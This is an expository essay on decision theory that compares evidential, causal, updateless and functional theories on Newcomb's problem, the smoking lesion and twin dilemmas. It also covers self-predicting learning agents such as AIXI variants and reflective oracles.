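In Newcomb's problem with the usual 99% accuracy, suppose the agent thinks the two forecasts equally likely and leans towards neither act. If it is certain that nothing settles its choice, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking two is worth $501,000. If it is certain that something does, the values are $990,000 and $11,000. If its credence in D is one half, P(D | C) is 1/3, because in half of the cases where the facts settle the choice, they rule out the act in question. Taking one box is then worth about $663,000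 and taking two about $338,000. By the same calculation, the agent takes one box whenever its credence in D is above about 0.2%.

The values of the acts also jump. Two-boxing stays $1,000 better if the agent becomes certain that the unaffected facts give one of its acts a probability of 0.99, then 0.999, then 0.9999. But when the agent becomes certain that those facts settle its act completely, one-boxing becomes better by $979,000. Kment replies that both acts are still possible at a probability of 0.9999, so the agent learns nothing by assuming that an act is possible. If the facts settle the choice, only the act the agent will take is possible, so by assuming that an act is possible, the agent learns which act it will take.

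Joyce would treat the possibility of D differently. He argues that you don't face a real choice if the facts settle what you do, so you should evaluate your acts only on the assumption that the facts don't settle it. Kment thinks this gives the wrong answer to a bet on determinism. Suppose you are nearly sure that determinism is true. Betting on it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. On Joyce's approach, as Kment extends it, you should ignore the possibility that determinism is true and bet against determinism to win $1.

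However, Kment's weights don't distinguish the twin case from the smoking lesion case. On his account, an agent that is certain the past settles its choice, and can't observe any craving, should abstain from smoking and cooperate with its twin, while one that is certain nothing settles its choice should smoke and defect. Kment also needs causal notions to say which facts are unaffected, so someone hoping to replace those notions with conditioning can't simply adopt his account.

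### What makes a twin different from a lesion

CDT recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem and defecting in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because the act causes neither the lesion nor the twin's choice. Conditioning on the act alone recommends abstaining and cooperating. Anyone who thinks the agent should smoke and cooperate has to explain why the act's correlation with the twin's choice should affect the decision when its correlation with the lesion shouldn't.

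A test of causal independence does not separate the smoking lesion from the twin prisoner's dilemma. *Egan and Agents* proposes a modified evidential decision theory (EDT) that holds a feature fixed if it matters to the agent and is correlated with the acts but causally independent of them. Both the lesion and the twin's choice meet these conditions, so the agent would smoke in the first case but also defect in the second.

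The tickle defence suggests a better test: whether the act is still evidence about the state once the agent has taken into account everything it knows about what led to its decision. In the lesion case, the act is no longer evidence if the agent can feel the craving. But suppose two copies of a deterministic program receive the same input. Each may know the program and the input, but it doesn't know the output until it has finished deciding. Its choice remains evidence about the other copy's choice because both are results of the same computation. This test uses only the agent's credences, and an agent that conditions on all it knows applies it automatically.

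A reader of *Smoking Lesion Steelman* argued that CDT and EDT must agree for any agent that can observe its internal states just before it decides, since nothing else influences the decision. Demski doubted that this was obvious, because nobody has a good account of causal graphs for uncertainty about the results of computations. This matters in cases with twins, where knowing all the inputs doesn't screen off the other copy's choice from the agent's own unless the agent also knows what the inputs will lead it to do.

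So the agent needs to know enough about itself to recognise the craving, but not so much that it can already predict its choice. If the agent knew in advance that it would cooperate, it would expect the twin to cooperate whatever it did, and defecting would look better. Demski's robots, by contrast, know too little about themselves to discount the evidence their acts provide. The cosmic ray that corrupts a calculation poses a similar problem, because it may not cause any feeling that the agent could notice beforehand.

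Another test is whether the correlation persists among agents that all decide in the same way. When people with and without the lesion follow one rule and reach the same answer, as in the population of EDT agents with the same desires, the lesion no longer correlates with their choices. Two copies of a program still match, whatever rule they follow. An agent could discover this difference by observing others like itself, without any causal assumptions. But the test fails for Demski's robots, because a smoke-lover and a robot of the other type can follow the same rule and still act differently.

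John's case passes both tests, although he shouldn't pay. His choice is evidence about his choice in the other round, and no craving screens it off. For readers who think memory loss makes John irrational, Isaacs and Levinstein give a version in which a twin replaces the other round. The correlation is as genuine as in the prisoner's dilemma. But the twin's cooperation in that dilemma brings a better payoff, while the other payment here only changes what a red light means. To see that the other payment is worthless, John has to compare paying and not paying from the position he was in before the light came on.

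## What to suppose: this act, the whole policy or the decision procedure

When John compares paying and not paying from his position before the light came on, he is supposing that he pays whenever he sees red, rather than only that he pays now. Similarly, "I take this action" could mean that the agent acts in a certain way on one occasion, that it follows a policy that includes the act, or that its way of making decisions produces this act wherever it is used. These are different pieces of information, so conditioning on them can give the same act different values.

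### Conditioning or intervening, on the act or on its source

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) classifies decision theories by whether the agent conditions or intervenes, and by whether it does so on its act or on the decision rule that produces the act. A decision rule specifies what the agent does for each thing it might observe. If the agent has only one decision to make, the rule is its whole policy.

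A mechanised graph is a causal graph with a second node for each variable, representing the rule that determines the variable's value. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the agent's act, and a path runs from the same rule through the predictor's method to the prediction. The act and the prediction both affect the payoff, but neither affects the other.

If the agent conditions on its act, it learns about its decision rule and therefore about the prediction, so it takes one box. If it intervenes on its act, it cuts the causal link from the decision rule to the act, learns nothing about the prediction, and takes both boxes. If it intervenes on the decision rule instead, the change affects both the act and the prediction, and taking one box has the higher expected payoff. An agent can therefore intervene and still take one box, as long as it intervenes on something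 that influences the prediction.

This depends on how the predictor works. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. A decision rule the agent adopts later in life doesn't affect that forecast, so intervening on the rule again favours taking both boxes.

The options also require different knowledge. An agent can condition on an act by using records of what happened to similar agents who took it. To intervene on an act, it needs the results of an experiment in which an outsider assigned acts at random and the predictor couldn't foresee the assignment. To intervene on a decision rule, it needs the results of an experiment that assigned rules at random.

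### Evidence from the next act or from a whole policy

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extend both theories to agents that make a series of choices. At each step, the agent takes an act a and then makes an observation e, which has utility u(e). Let h be everything it has done and observed so far, and let π be the policy it will follow from the next step onwards. They define two evidential values and one causal value:

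Action-evidential: V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Policy-evidential: V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a, π) [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Causal: U(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, do(a)) [u(e) + U(h, a, e)]

The last term in each formula is the value of continuing with π after observing e, and it is 0 when no choices remain. π must also be consistent over time, meaning that it picks the act with the highest value in every situation the agent might reach.

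An action-evidential agent treats its past acts and the act it is considering as evidence. A policy-evidential agent also treats its later acts as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

A causal agent could likewise intervene on its later acts as well as its present one, but this wouldn't change what it expects to observe next. With two steps,

P(e₁ | do(a₁), do(a₂)) = Σₛ P(s) P(e₁ | s, a₁) Σₑ₂ P(e₂ | s, a₁, e₁, a₂)

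The inner sum covers everything the agent might observe at the second step, so it equals 1 whatever a₂ is. a₂ therefore drops out, which is why there is only one causal rule here. Conditioning on a₂ would add the factor P(a₂ | s, a₁, e₁), the agent's credence that it will take a₂ if the state is s. If the later act is correlated with the state, this factor varies with the state and doesn't drop out. A causal agent still cares about the effects of its later acts, but supposing them gives it no evidence about the state.

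In one example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing how many boxes to take. In its model, the box is full with probability one half, and the decision to look is no evidence about the contents. The predictor is right 99% of the time.

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
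| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

When evaluating the policy of looking and then taking both boxes, an action-evidential agent conditions only on looking, so its credence that the box is full stays at one half and it values the policy at 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on taking both boxes later, which lowers that credence to 0.01 and the value to 11,000.

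The plan to look and then take one box seems attractive to the policy-evidential agent, but it isn't consistent over time, because once the agent has looked, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever it saw. Both evidential agents foresee this, so they take one box without looking. The causal agent takes both boxes and is indifferent to looking.

Although the evidential agents act alike here, they disagree about how bad it would be to look. Suppose they must either look before they play or accept $100,000 to leave. The action-evidential agent assigns looking a value of $501,000, so it looks, takes both boxes and gets $11,000 on average. The policy-evidential agent accepts the $100,000.

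The action-evidential agent seems to go wrong because it plans to take both boxes after looking, but its model gives that act a probability of only one half. If the model matched the plan, the agent's credence in a full box would already be about 0.01, and the two evidential values would agree. Everitt and colleagues require the model to give every act a positive probability so that the agent can condition on it, but the probability of an act the agent doesn't plan to take could be much smaller than one half.

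Conditioning on a whole policy can also cause trouble in cases like the smoking lesion. Everitt and colleagues replace the lesion with a parasite that makes people fond of cats. In a simplified version of their example, half of all people have the parasite, which costs them 10 unless they pay 4 for a cure. If they met a kitten, 80% of those with the parasite would pet it, compared with 20% of those without. Kittens are rare, and the agent plans not to pet one.

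An action-evidential agent that hasn't met a kitten expects to lose about 5 without the cure, so it pays for the cure. A policy-evidential agent conditions on being someone who wouldn't pet a kitten, which lowers its credence in the parasite to 0.2. It then expects to lose 2, so it declines the cure. But if every agent in a population reasons this way, they all plan not to pet kittens, half of them still have the parasite, and they lose 5 each on average to save the 4 that the cure would have cost.

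The causal rule has a different problem, because the modeller has to decide which uncertainty belongs to the state and which is chance. Everitt and colleagues show that one can merge all the states into one and treat the remaining uncertainty as chance, without changing the probability of any series of acts and observations. This leaves the evidential values unchanged but makes the causal values equal to the action-evidential ones, because the agent is certain of the single state whatever it does. A causal agent with this model takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues regard how to divide the uncertainty as an open question.

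### A full box in plain view

Neither evidential rule favours one-boxing once the agent has seen the million. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and that the predictor fills the second one if she forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The agent sees the million. Its credence that the box is full is now 1 whatever it does, so

V(one box | seen full) = 1,000,000

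V(both boxes | seen full) = 1,001,000

and EDT agrees with CDT that it should take both.

Yet agents that would do this rarely see a full box. If the forecast is right 99% of the time, they get

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

on average. An agent that would take one box on seeing the million, and both boxes otherwise, gets

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

As MacDermott and colleagues point out, causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves in advance to leave the thousand if they could.

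To solve this problem, the agent has to compare decision rules instead of acts, and compare them as though it had not yet looked. If it holds fixed that it has seen the million, any rule that tells it to take both boxes here is still worth $1,001,000. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateless if it evaluates decision rules from the standpoint before the observation, and updateful if it evaluates acts given what the agent has observed. Updateless EDT therefore conditions on the decision rule but not on what the agent has since observed.

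The predictor's task needs careful wording. Suppose she tries to forecast what the agent will actually do, and the agent follows the rule "take one box only if the million is missing". If she forecasts one box, she puts the million in and the agent takes both. If she forecasts both, she leaves the million out and the agent takes one. So no predictor could be accurate about this agent. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by making predictions depend on the decision rule, which includes what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

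Yudkowsky and Soares defend leaving the thousand by comparing this case to Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take it to the city only if it is going to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent has arrived, paying gains it nothing, so causal and evidential agents wouldn't pay. If they know this about themselves, they can't honestly promise to pay, so she will probably leave them to die. Many people think a rational agent would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the two problems equivalent and suspect that the difference in intuitions comes from how the stories are told.

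They also argue that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, but an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before entering the room with the boxes.

Someone looking at the million could reply that these arguments show the benefit of being disposed to leave the thousand, but not the benefit of leaving it now. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Joyce and Simon Burgess accept that a rational agent may want to commit in advance to an act it would later reject. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a theory is a poor candidate for the right theory of rational choice if, by its own standards, agents should stop following it.

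An updateless agent also needs to know which credences to go back to. The puzzle specifies what the agent believed before it looked. Outside such puzzles, an agent may have just learned about the predictor, and it would have to work out how likely it should have thought it was to meet this predictor, compared with every other one it might have met.

### A decision made before the prediction

Some theorists keep the causal method but apply it to something earlier than the act. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn argues that causal theorists should take one box, although he had supported two-boxing since the 1970s. His argument depends on the difference between an act and the decision that causes it.

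He introduces this difference with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and if you foresee this, it is hard to see how you could form the intention.

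Spohn replies that you can decide before midnight to drink, and that this decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink brings you $10,000 and a few hours of illness, which is better than getting neither. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so you drink at noon.

He uses the term "reflexive decision graph" for a graph that includes the agent's decisions as well as its acts. In his graph for Newcomb's problem, the decision causes both the act and the prediction, so intervening on the decision favours taking one box. If we remove the decision from the graph, an arrow from the act to the prediction remains. This arrow means only that the act and the prediction have a common cause in the decision, not that the act affects the past.

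Eells drew a different graph, in which some earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision. His tickle defence then applies, and the agent should take both boxes. Spohn agrees that two-boxing is right if Eells's graph is right.

The same distinction applies to smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, an agent with the desire should smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking, Spohn thinks a rational agent should neither have the desire nor smoke. His theory can therefore recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem, and it attributes the difference to what the decision causes in each case.

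The main objection is that people in Newcomb's problem seem to decide while standing in front of the boxes, after the prediction. Spohn answers that an agent may have been committed to taking one box all along, simply by being rational, and may discover this by deliberating. He compares the commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem.

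Spohn's reliance on an earlier commitment seems to be a serious weakness. An agent that finds no such commitment, and works out what to do only now, can't influence the prediction by deciding, so by Spohn's own reasoning it should take both boxes. His graph also doesn't support cooperating with a twin unless one twin's decision causes the other's.

### Choosing the output of a decision procedure

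Functional decision theory (FDT) intervenes on something more abstract. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function, which takes its beliefs and observations as input and returns an act. If f is this function and x the agent's input, FDT recommends the act a that maximises

E[u | do(f(x) = a)]

where E is the expected value. The agent asks what would happen if f returned a for this input, wherever anyone or anything computes it.

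Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate what they call subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too, because both displays depend on the same sum. If the calculators both happen to be pink, their colours match but don't depend on each other in this way.

A twin computes the same function f as the agent, and a good predictor has an accurate model of f, so an agent following FDT cooperates with its twin and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It also leaves the thousand when it can see that the other box is full, since the predictor has forecast what f returns for that input. In the smoking lesion case, the agent smokes because the lesion doesn't depend on what f returns.

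MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as updateless CDT with logical instead of physical causation. A physical intervention on an agent's decision rule doesn't affect its twin's rule, even if both come from the same source code. A logical intervention changes how that code behaves everywhere, so it affects both twins. Since an agent can also intervene logically while taking its observations into account, their classification contains six theories.

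| What the agent supposes | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act (EDT) | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Intervene on the act, physically (CDT) | Both | Both | Defect |
| Intervene on the act, logically (updateful FDT) | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Condition on the decision rule (updateless EDT) | One box | One box | Cooperate |
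| Intervene on the decision rule, physically (updateless CDT) | One box | One box | Defect |
| Intervene on the decision rule, logically (FDT) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The main objection to FDT is that it requires the agent to suppose something logically impossible. If f returns "cooperate" for some input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To evaluate defecting, the agent has to suppose that f returns "defect" for that same input, and there is no satisfactory account of how to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

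Another option is for the agent to ask what would happen if it used a different function. But the predictor has forecast what the agent's actual function returns. The agent would have to imagine her forecasting as though its actual function behaved like the different one, which brings back the same problem.

They also point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent needs to answer only a few questions of this kind, mostly about how predictors would respond to it.

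Even if agents can reason in this way, they still need to know what depends on what. Experiments can reveal the effects of changing an act or a decision rule, but nobody can change what a function returns and observe the result. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we can't yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn what FDT requires it to know. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. For now, whoever draws the graph has to decide that the prediction depends on the agent's function and the lesion doesn't, so FDT doesn't yet give an independent way to tell the two cases apart.

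MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It gives the same answers as FDT in all three problems in the table, and an agent can learn the probabilities it needs by observing others. If John follows it, he also doesn't pay, because he compares the two rules from his position before any light came on. But updateless EDT still has difficulty with the smoking lesion, because following a rule of abstaining can be as good a sign of not having the lesion as abstaining itself. MacDermott and colleagues give little weight to such cases because philosophers question whether they are well defined.

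### Whether "I" includes a copy

A predictor may forecast an agent's choice by running a copy of the agent and watching what the copy does. The copy would seem to see two boxes in front of it, so an agent that seems to see two boxes can't be sure that it is the original.

Whether it is the copy or the original matters little to an agent that conditions on its own act, because in either case the act is evidence about what the other will do. A causal agent has more reason to care, because the copy's choice determines whether the opaque box is full, while the original's choice only determines whether it gets the extra thousand. Scott Aaronson and others have suggested that CDT may therefore recommend one-boxing.

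Cooper and colleagues calculate the difference for an agent with a credence of 1/2 in being the copy. If it is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If it is the original, taking one box costs it $1,000. The causal advantage of one-boxing is therefore

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

A credence of just under 0.1% in being the copy would make the two choices equally good. But the argument assumes that the agent cares only about the original's money, even if it is the copy. A copy that wanted money for itself would have no reason to fill a box that someone else will open.

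The argument also works with transparent boxes if the predictor shows the copy a full box and watches what it does. Suppose the copy is perfect and the agent is disposed to take both boxes. The original will then find the second box empty, so only the copy will see a million. An agent with this disposition that sees the million should therefore conclude that it is the copy and that taking one box will cause the original's box to be full.

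When the predictor is less accurate, the agent has to decide how likely it is to be the copy. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, she decides at random whether to fill the box. On tails, she runs a copy of the agent and fills the box only if the copy one-boxes. Overall, she is right 75% of the time. This resembles the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, because the agent faces the choice once after heads and twice after tails. A halfer's credence in being the copy is 1/4 and a thirder's is 1/3, so one-boxing has a causal advantage of $249,250 for the halfer and about $332,667 for the thirder.

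The thirder's figure is related to how good the policy looks in advance. If an agent takes one box with probability p, its expected payoff before the coin toss is

1,000,000(0.25 + 0.5p) + 1,000(1 − p) = 251,000 + 499,000p

As p rises from 0 to 1, this increases by $499,000. The agent faces the choice 1.5 times on average, counting the copy, so the increase per choice is about $332,667. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general result of this kind for problems where only exact copies of the agent are correlated with it. If the agent's credence in being in each situation is proportional to how often it can expect to be there, CDT permits the policy that is best in advance.

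Cooper and colleagues ask whether this still holds if the other party isn't a copy. In their example, Dorothea is in a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

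1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave the same way if, for each of her choices, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and then, with probability 5/6, did what most of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. There would be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated. With this credence, CDT permits her three policies. She may cooperate with probability about 0.88, which is the best policy in advance and is worth about 2.19. She may defect, which is worth about 2.08. She may also cooperate with probability about 0.36, which is worth about 1.68 and is the worst policy of all.

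CDT permits the worst policy as well as the best because the expected payoff, as a function of the policy, has zero slope at both. The agent compares its acts by assuming that it otherwise follows the policy, so where the slope is zero it finds neither act better. Cooper and colleagues find self-locating beliefs that make CDT permit the best policy whenever the other party's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy, but these beliefs don't ensure that CDT rules out worse policies.

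Dorothea also seems to have no reason to believe that she may be a simulation if Theodora isn't running any. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act exactly as the agent does. This is plausible if the predictor runs the agent's program, but less so if the predictor relies on a questionnaire, since nothing in a questionnaire faces a choice.

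If a tiny change in the agent's policy can make the other party's behaviour change abruptly, there may be no beliefs that lead CDT to permit the policy that is best in advance. Cooper and colleagues describe a problem in which they prove this for agents whose beliefs meet two conditions. The agent must give some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and it must give none to being in a situation that never arises under its policy.

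## Learning agents that predict their own actions

An agent that conditions on its own act needs credences about how its acts correlate with the states of the world. In the cases so far, the problem description has usually supplied these credences. A learning agent has to get them from experience, so it needs hypotheses that describe its own behaviour along with the rest of the world. Several researchers have defined such agents, mostly by modifying AIXI. The agents require unlimited computing power, so nobody can run them, but researchers can prove theorems about what they would learn and how they would choose.

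### Letting acts change the hypotheses

AIXI is the idealised learner that, as a cleaning robot, would keep going back into a radioactive room with a plan to behave properly. It learns by Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting sequences. The method gives every program that could have produced the data a starting weight that halves with each extra bit of length, so a program starts with 1,024 times the weight of one ten bits longer. Each prediction is a weighted average over the programs, and programs that predict badly lose weight. If one of the programs is correct, the method's total expected error over all time, in bits, is at most that program's length.

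AIXI's hypotheses are environments, meaning programs that take its acts as inputs and return observations, including rewards. Let h be everything the agent has done and observed so far, w(ν) the current weight of environment ν, and M the weighted average of all the hypotheses. After act a and observation e, the weights become

new w(ν) = w(ν) × ν(e | h, a) / M(e | h, a)

AIXI treats its act only as an input, so taking the act never changes a weight by itself. It compares all its possible acts using the same weights, as an agent does when it calculates causal values.

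The obvious change is to apply Solomonoff's method to the whole sequence of acts and observations. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but according to Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, nobody seems to have analysed it in detail. They call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses λ assigns probabilities to the agent's acts as well as to its observations, so supposing an act changes the weights:

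w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / M(a | h)

For example, suppose that an agent in Newcomb's problem has two hypotheses left, with equal weight. Under the first, it takes one box with probability 0.9 and the opaque box is full. Under the second, it takes one box with probability 0.1 and the opaque box is empty. AIXI would use only what these hypotheses imply about the box, so its credence in a full box would be 0.5 for both acts. One-boxing would then be worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Joint AIXI follows the action-evidential rule of Everitt and colleagues, and gives the first hypothesis a weight of 0.9 when it supposes that it takes one box and 0.1 when it supposes that it takes both. One-boxing is then worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

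### An environment that joint AIXI may fail to learn

Solomonoff's guarantee requires one of the hypotheses to be correct. Joint AIXI's hypotheses are programs, but no program can calculate the acts joint AIXI would choose, because finding the best act against a mixture of all programs is harder than running any of them. So none of its hypotheses describes its behaviour exactly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore make no assumption about where the acts come from and ask what joint AIXI would learn if an adversary had chosen them.

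They prove that joint AIXI can fail in what may be the simplest environment that responds to acts. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same number as its reward. For some sequences of acts, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match its act, and the total probability it assigns to the correct rewards shrinks to zero. For AIXI, that probability stays above a fixed positive number, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses.

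The failure depends on a technical feature of Solomonoff's method. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, it learns to predict every deterministic environment among its hypotheses, whatever acts the adversary chooses. This suggests that updating on its own acts doesn't by itself prevent the agent from learning, at least in deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter think the result probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, but this is an open question.

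The negative result is also weak evidence of how joint AIXI would behave in practice, because no program could generate the harmful sequences of acts, and joint AIXI may never choose one. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe an agent that falls between the two. It has the same hypotheses as joint AIXI but updates their weights only on observations. They think this agent gives some weight to both CDT and EDT, since some of its hypotheses are themselves mixtures that respond to acts as evidence, but uses the standards of CDT to decide how much each deserves.

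### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Solomonoff's guarantee applies to an agent's own acts only if the agent is among its own hypotheses. But programs can't always predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs and each has the other's source code. If each could predict the other, the first would always choose the same side as the second, and the second would always choose the opposite side from the first. They can't both do this. If each tries to predict the other by running its program, neither ever finishes.

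A reflective oracle, a device like the one Taylor's agent consults, avoids this problem by sometimes answering at random. A program can ask it whether a program T returns 1 with probability greater than p, where T always returns 0 or 1 and may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities.

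Suppose a program asks an oracle whether it will return 1 with a probability greater than 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the probability were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer yes, and the program would always return 0. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer no, and the program would always return 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.5, which it is if the oracle answers yes half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers every such question consistently. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem similar to the ones game theorists use to prove that games have equilibria.

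An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts, 0 and 1. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it writes a program that returns 1 with probability

(U(1) − U(0) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this exceeds one half, which it does exactly when act 1 has the higher causal value. If act 0 pays $20 and act 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, the probability is 0.375. The oracle answers no, and the agent takes the $20. It never has to run a simulation of its environment, so it doesn't get into an endless loop even if the environment contains other agents that consult the oracle about it.

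### What the oracle does in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, suppose that Death fills in his appointment book by running the man's own decision program, which consults a reflective oracle. If q is the probability that the program returns "Aleppo", then

U(stay) = q

U(go) = (1 − q) − 0.1 = 0.9 − q

If q were above 0.45, staying would be better, so the oracle would have to recommend staying and q would be 0. If q were below 0.45, going would be better and q would be 1. The only consistent value is 0.45, which makes the two acts equally good.

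The oracle thus puts the man at the balance point without any deliberation. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their condition on oracles to ratifiability. Going to Aleppo with probability 0.45 is ratifiable, unlike going for certain, because a man who learns that he will randomise this way has no reason to prefer either city. Different calls to the oracle are independent, so Death couldn't learn where the man will go even by running a perfect copy of his program. Death's forecast is right with probability 0.45² + 0.55², or 50.5%, instead of 99%. The man would lose this protection if Death could foresee the oracle's answer to him, just as he would if Death had simulated his mental coin.

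When several of these agents interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, possibly random, in which no player would gain by changing only its own policy. In matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. In Fusco's New Jersey case, if the predictor runs the agent's program, one oracle always recommends staying in Hoboken, another always recommends going to Secaucus, and a third recommends going with probability 0.4. The agent's values don't determine which oracle it has.

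Twins that use a reflective oracle in this way still defect, as other causal agents do. Consistent self-prediction isn't enough for cooperation, because the agent also has to condition on its act when it compares its options.

### Self-reflective AIXI

Reflective oracles make it possible to widen AIXI's hypotheses to include every program that can consult the oracle, and therefore agents that reason with its help. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor used this to define a reflective AIXI. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later showed that there is a reflective oracle whose answers an ordinary program can approximate. The program's guesses eventually settle on the right values, though nobody can tell when they have. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but they see its reliance on unlimited computing power as a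 serious limitation.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues published in 2023, also predicts its own policy. It updates its hypotheses about the environment only on observations, and a separate set about its own policy only on its acts. Since its acts don't change its beliefs about the environment, it isn't an evidential agent.

Wyeth combines these ideas in the agent that he prefers to AIXI for the radioactive room, which he calls self-reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, and each describes acts and observations together. It takes the act with the highest value of

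V(a) = E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + … | h, a]

where E is the expected value, the r's are the rewards from now on and the γ's are discount factors that give later rewards less weight. The agent conditions on its next act and predicts all the later ones.

When an agent's hypotheses are ordinary programs, its behavior can depend considerably on whether it models its acts and observations separately or together. Wyeth argues that this choice matters much less with a reflective oracle. Each kind of mixture gives every possible history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it, so an agent that starts with either assumption can learn that the other is correct.

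The value V(a) is always defined, because the mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. But very small positive probabilities can still lead to bad choices, as the cosmic ray problem showed. Wyeth leaves open what would happen if the agent read its own source code and the probabilities of some acts fell close to zero.

Interference with the agent's acts can help here by making the agent explore acts it would not choose. Suppose a fault sometimes replaces the chosen act, and every act has at least some fixed chance of happening this way. Wyeth argues that the agent's values will then converge on the true ones, provided that a program with the oracle can describe the environment, the agent and the fault.

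### Sink or swim

To predict its later acts, an agent also needs some trust in itself. In one example, an agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink, so without that trust it may never jump in.

Let staying put be worth 0, reaching the other island 10 and drowning −100. If s is the agent's credence that it will swim, given that it jumps, then

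V(jump) = 10s − 100(1 − s) = 110s − 100

This is positive only if s is above 10/11, or about 91%. An agent with a credence of 0.95 values jumping at 4.5 and jumps, while an agent with a credence of 0.9 values it at −1 and stays. Both would certainly swim once in the water, where swimming is worth 10 and sinking −100, but the agent that stays on the island never learns that it would.

An agent that planned its whole policy would compare "jump and swim", worth 10, with staying, and jump. But if it planned this way, it would also go back into the radioactive room. Wyeth thinks there may be an unavoidable trade-off between the two cases.

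Wyeth tries to show that an agent will do almost as well as possible if it trusts itself enough, even though it never plans more than one step ahead. His theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the agent is nearly certain how the environment works. The agent must also be nearly certain that it will always choose as self-reflective AIXI does. However, Wyeth has since noted in his post that the theorem is currently broken. One step of the proof assumes that the agent values later acts as highly as the best plan would allow. But the agent may underestimate the value of acts it wouldn't take, and then the step fails. He thinks it may be possible to repair the result with "cooperative" oracles, but doubts that it is true as stated.

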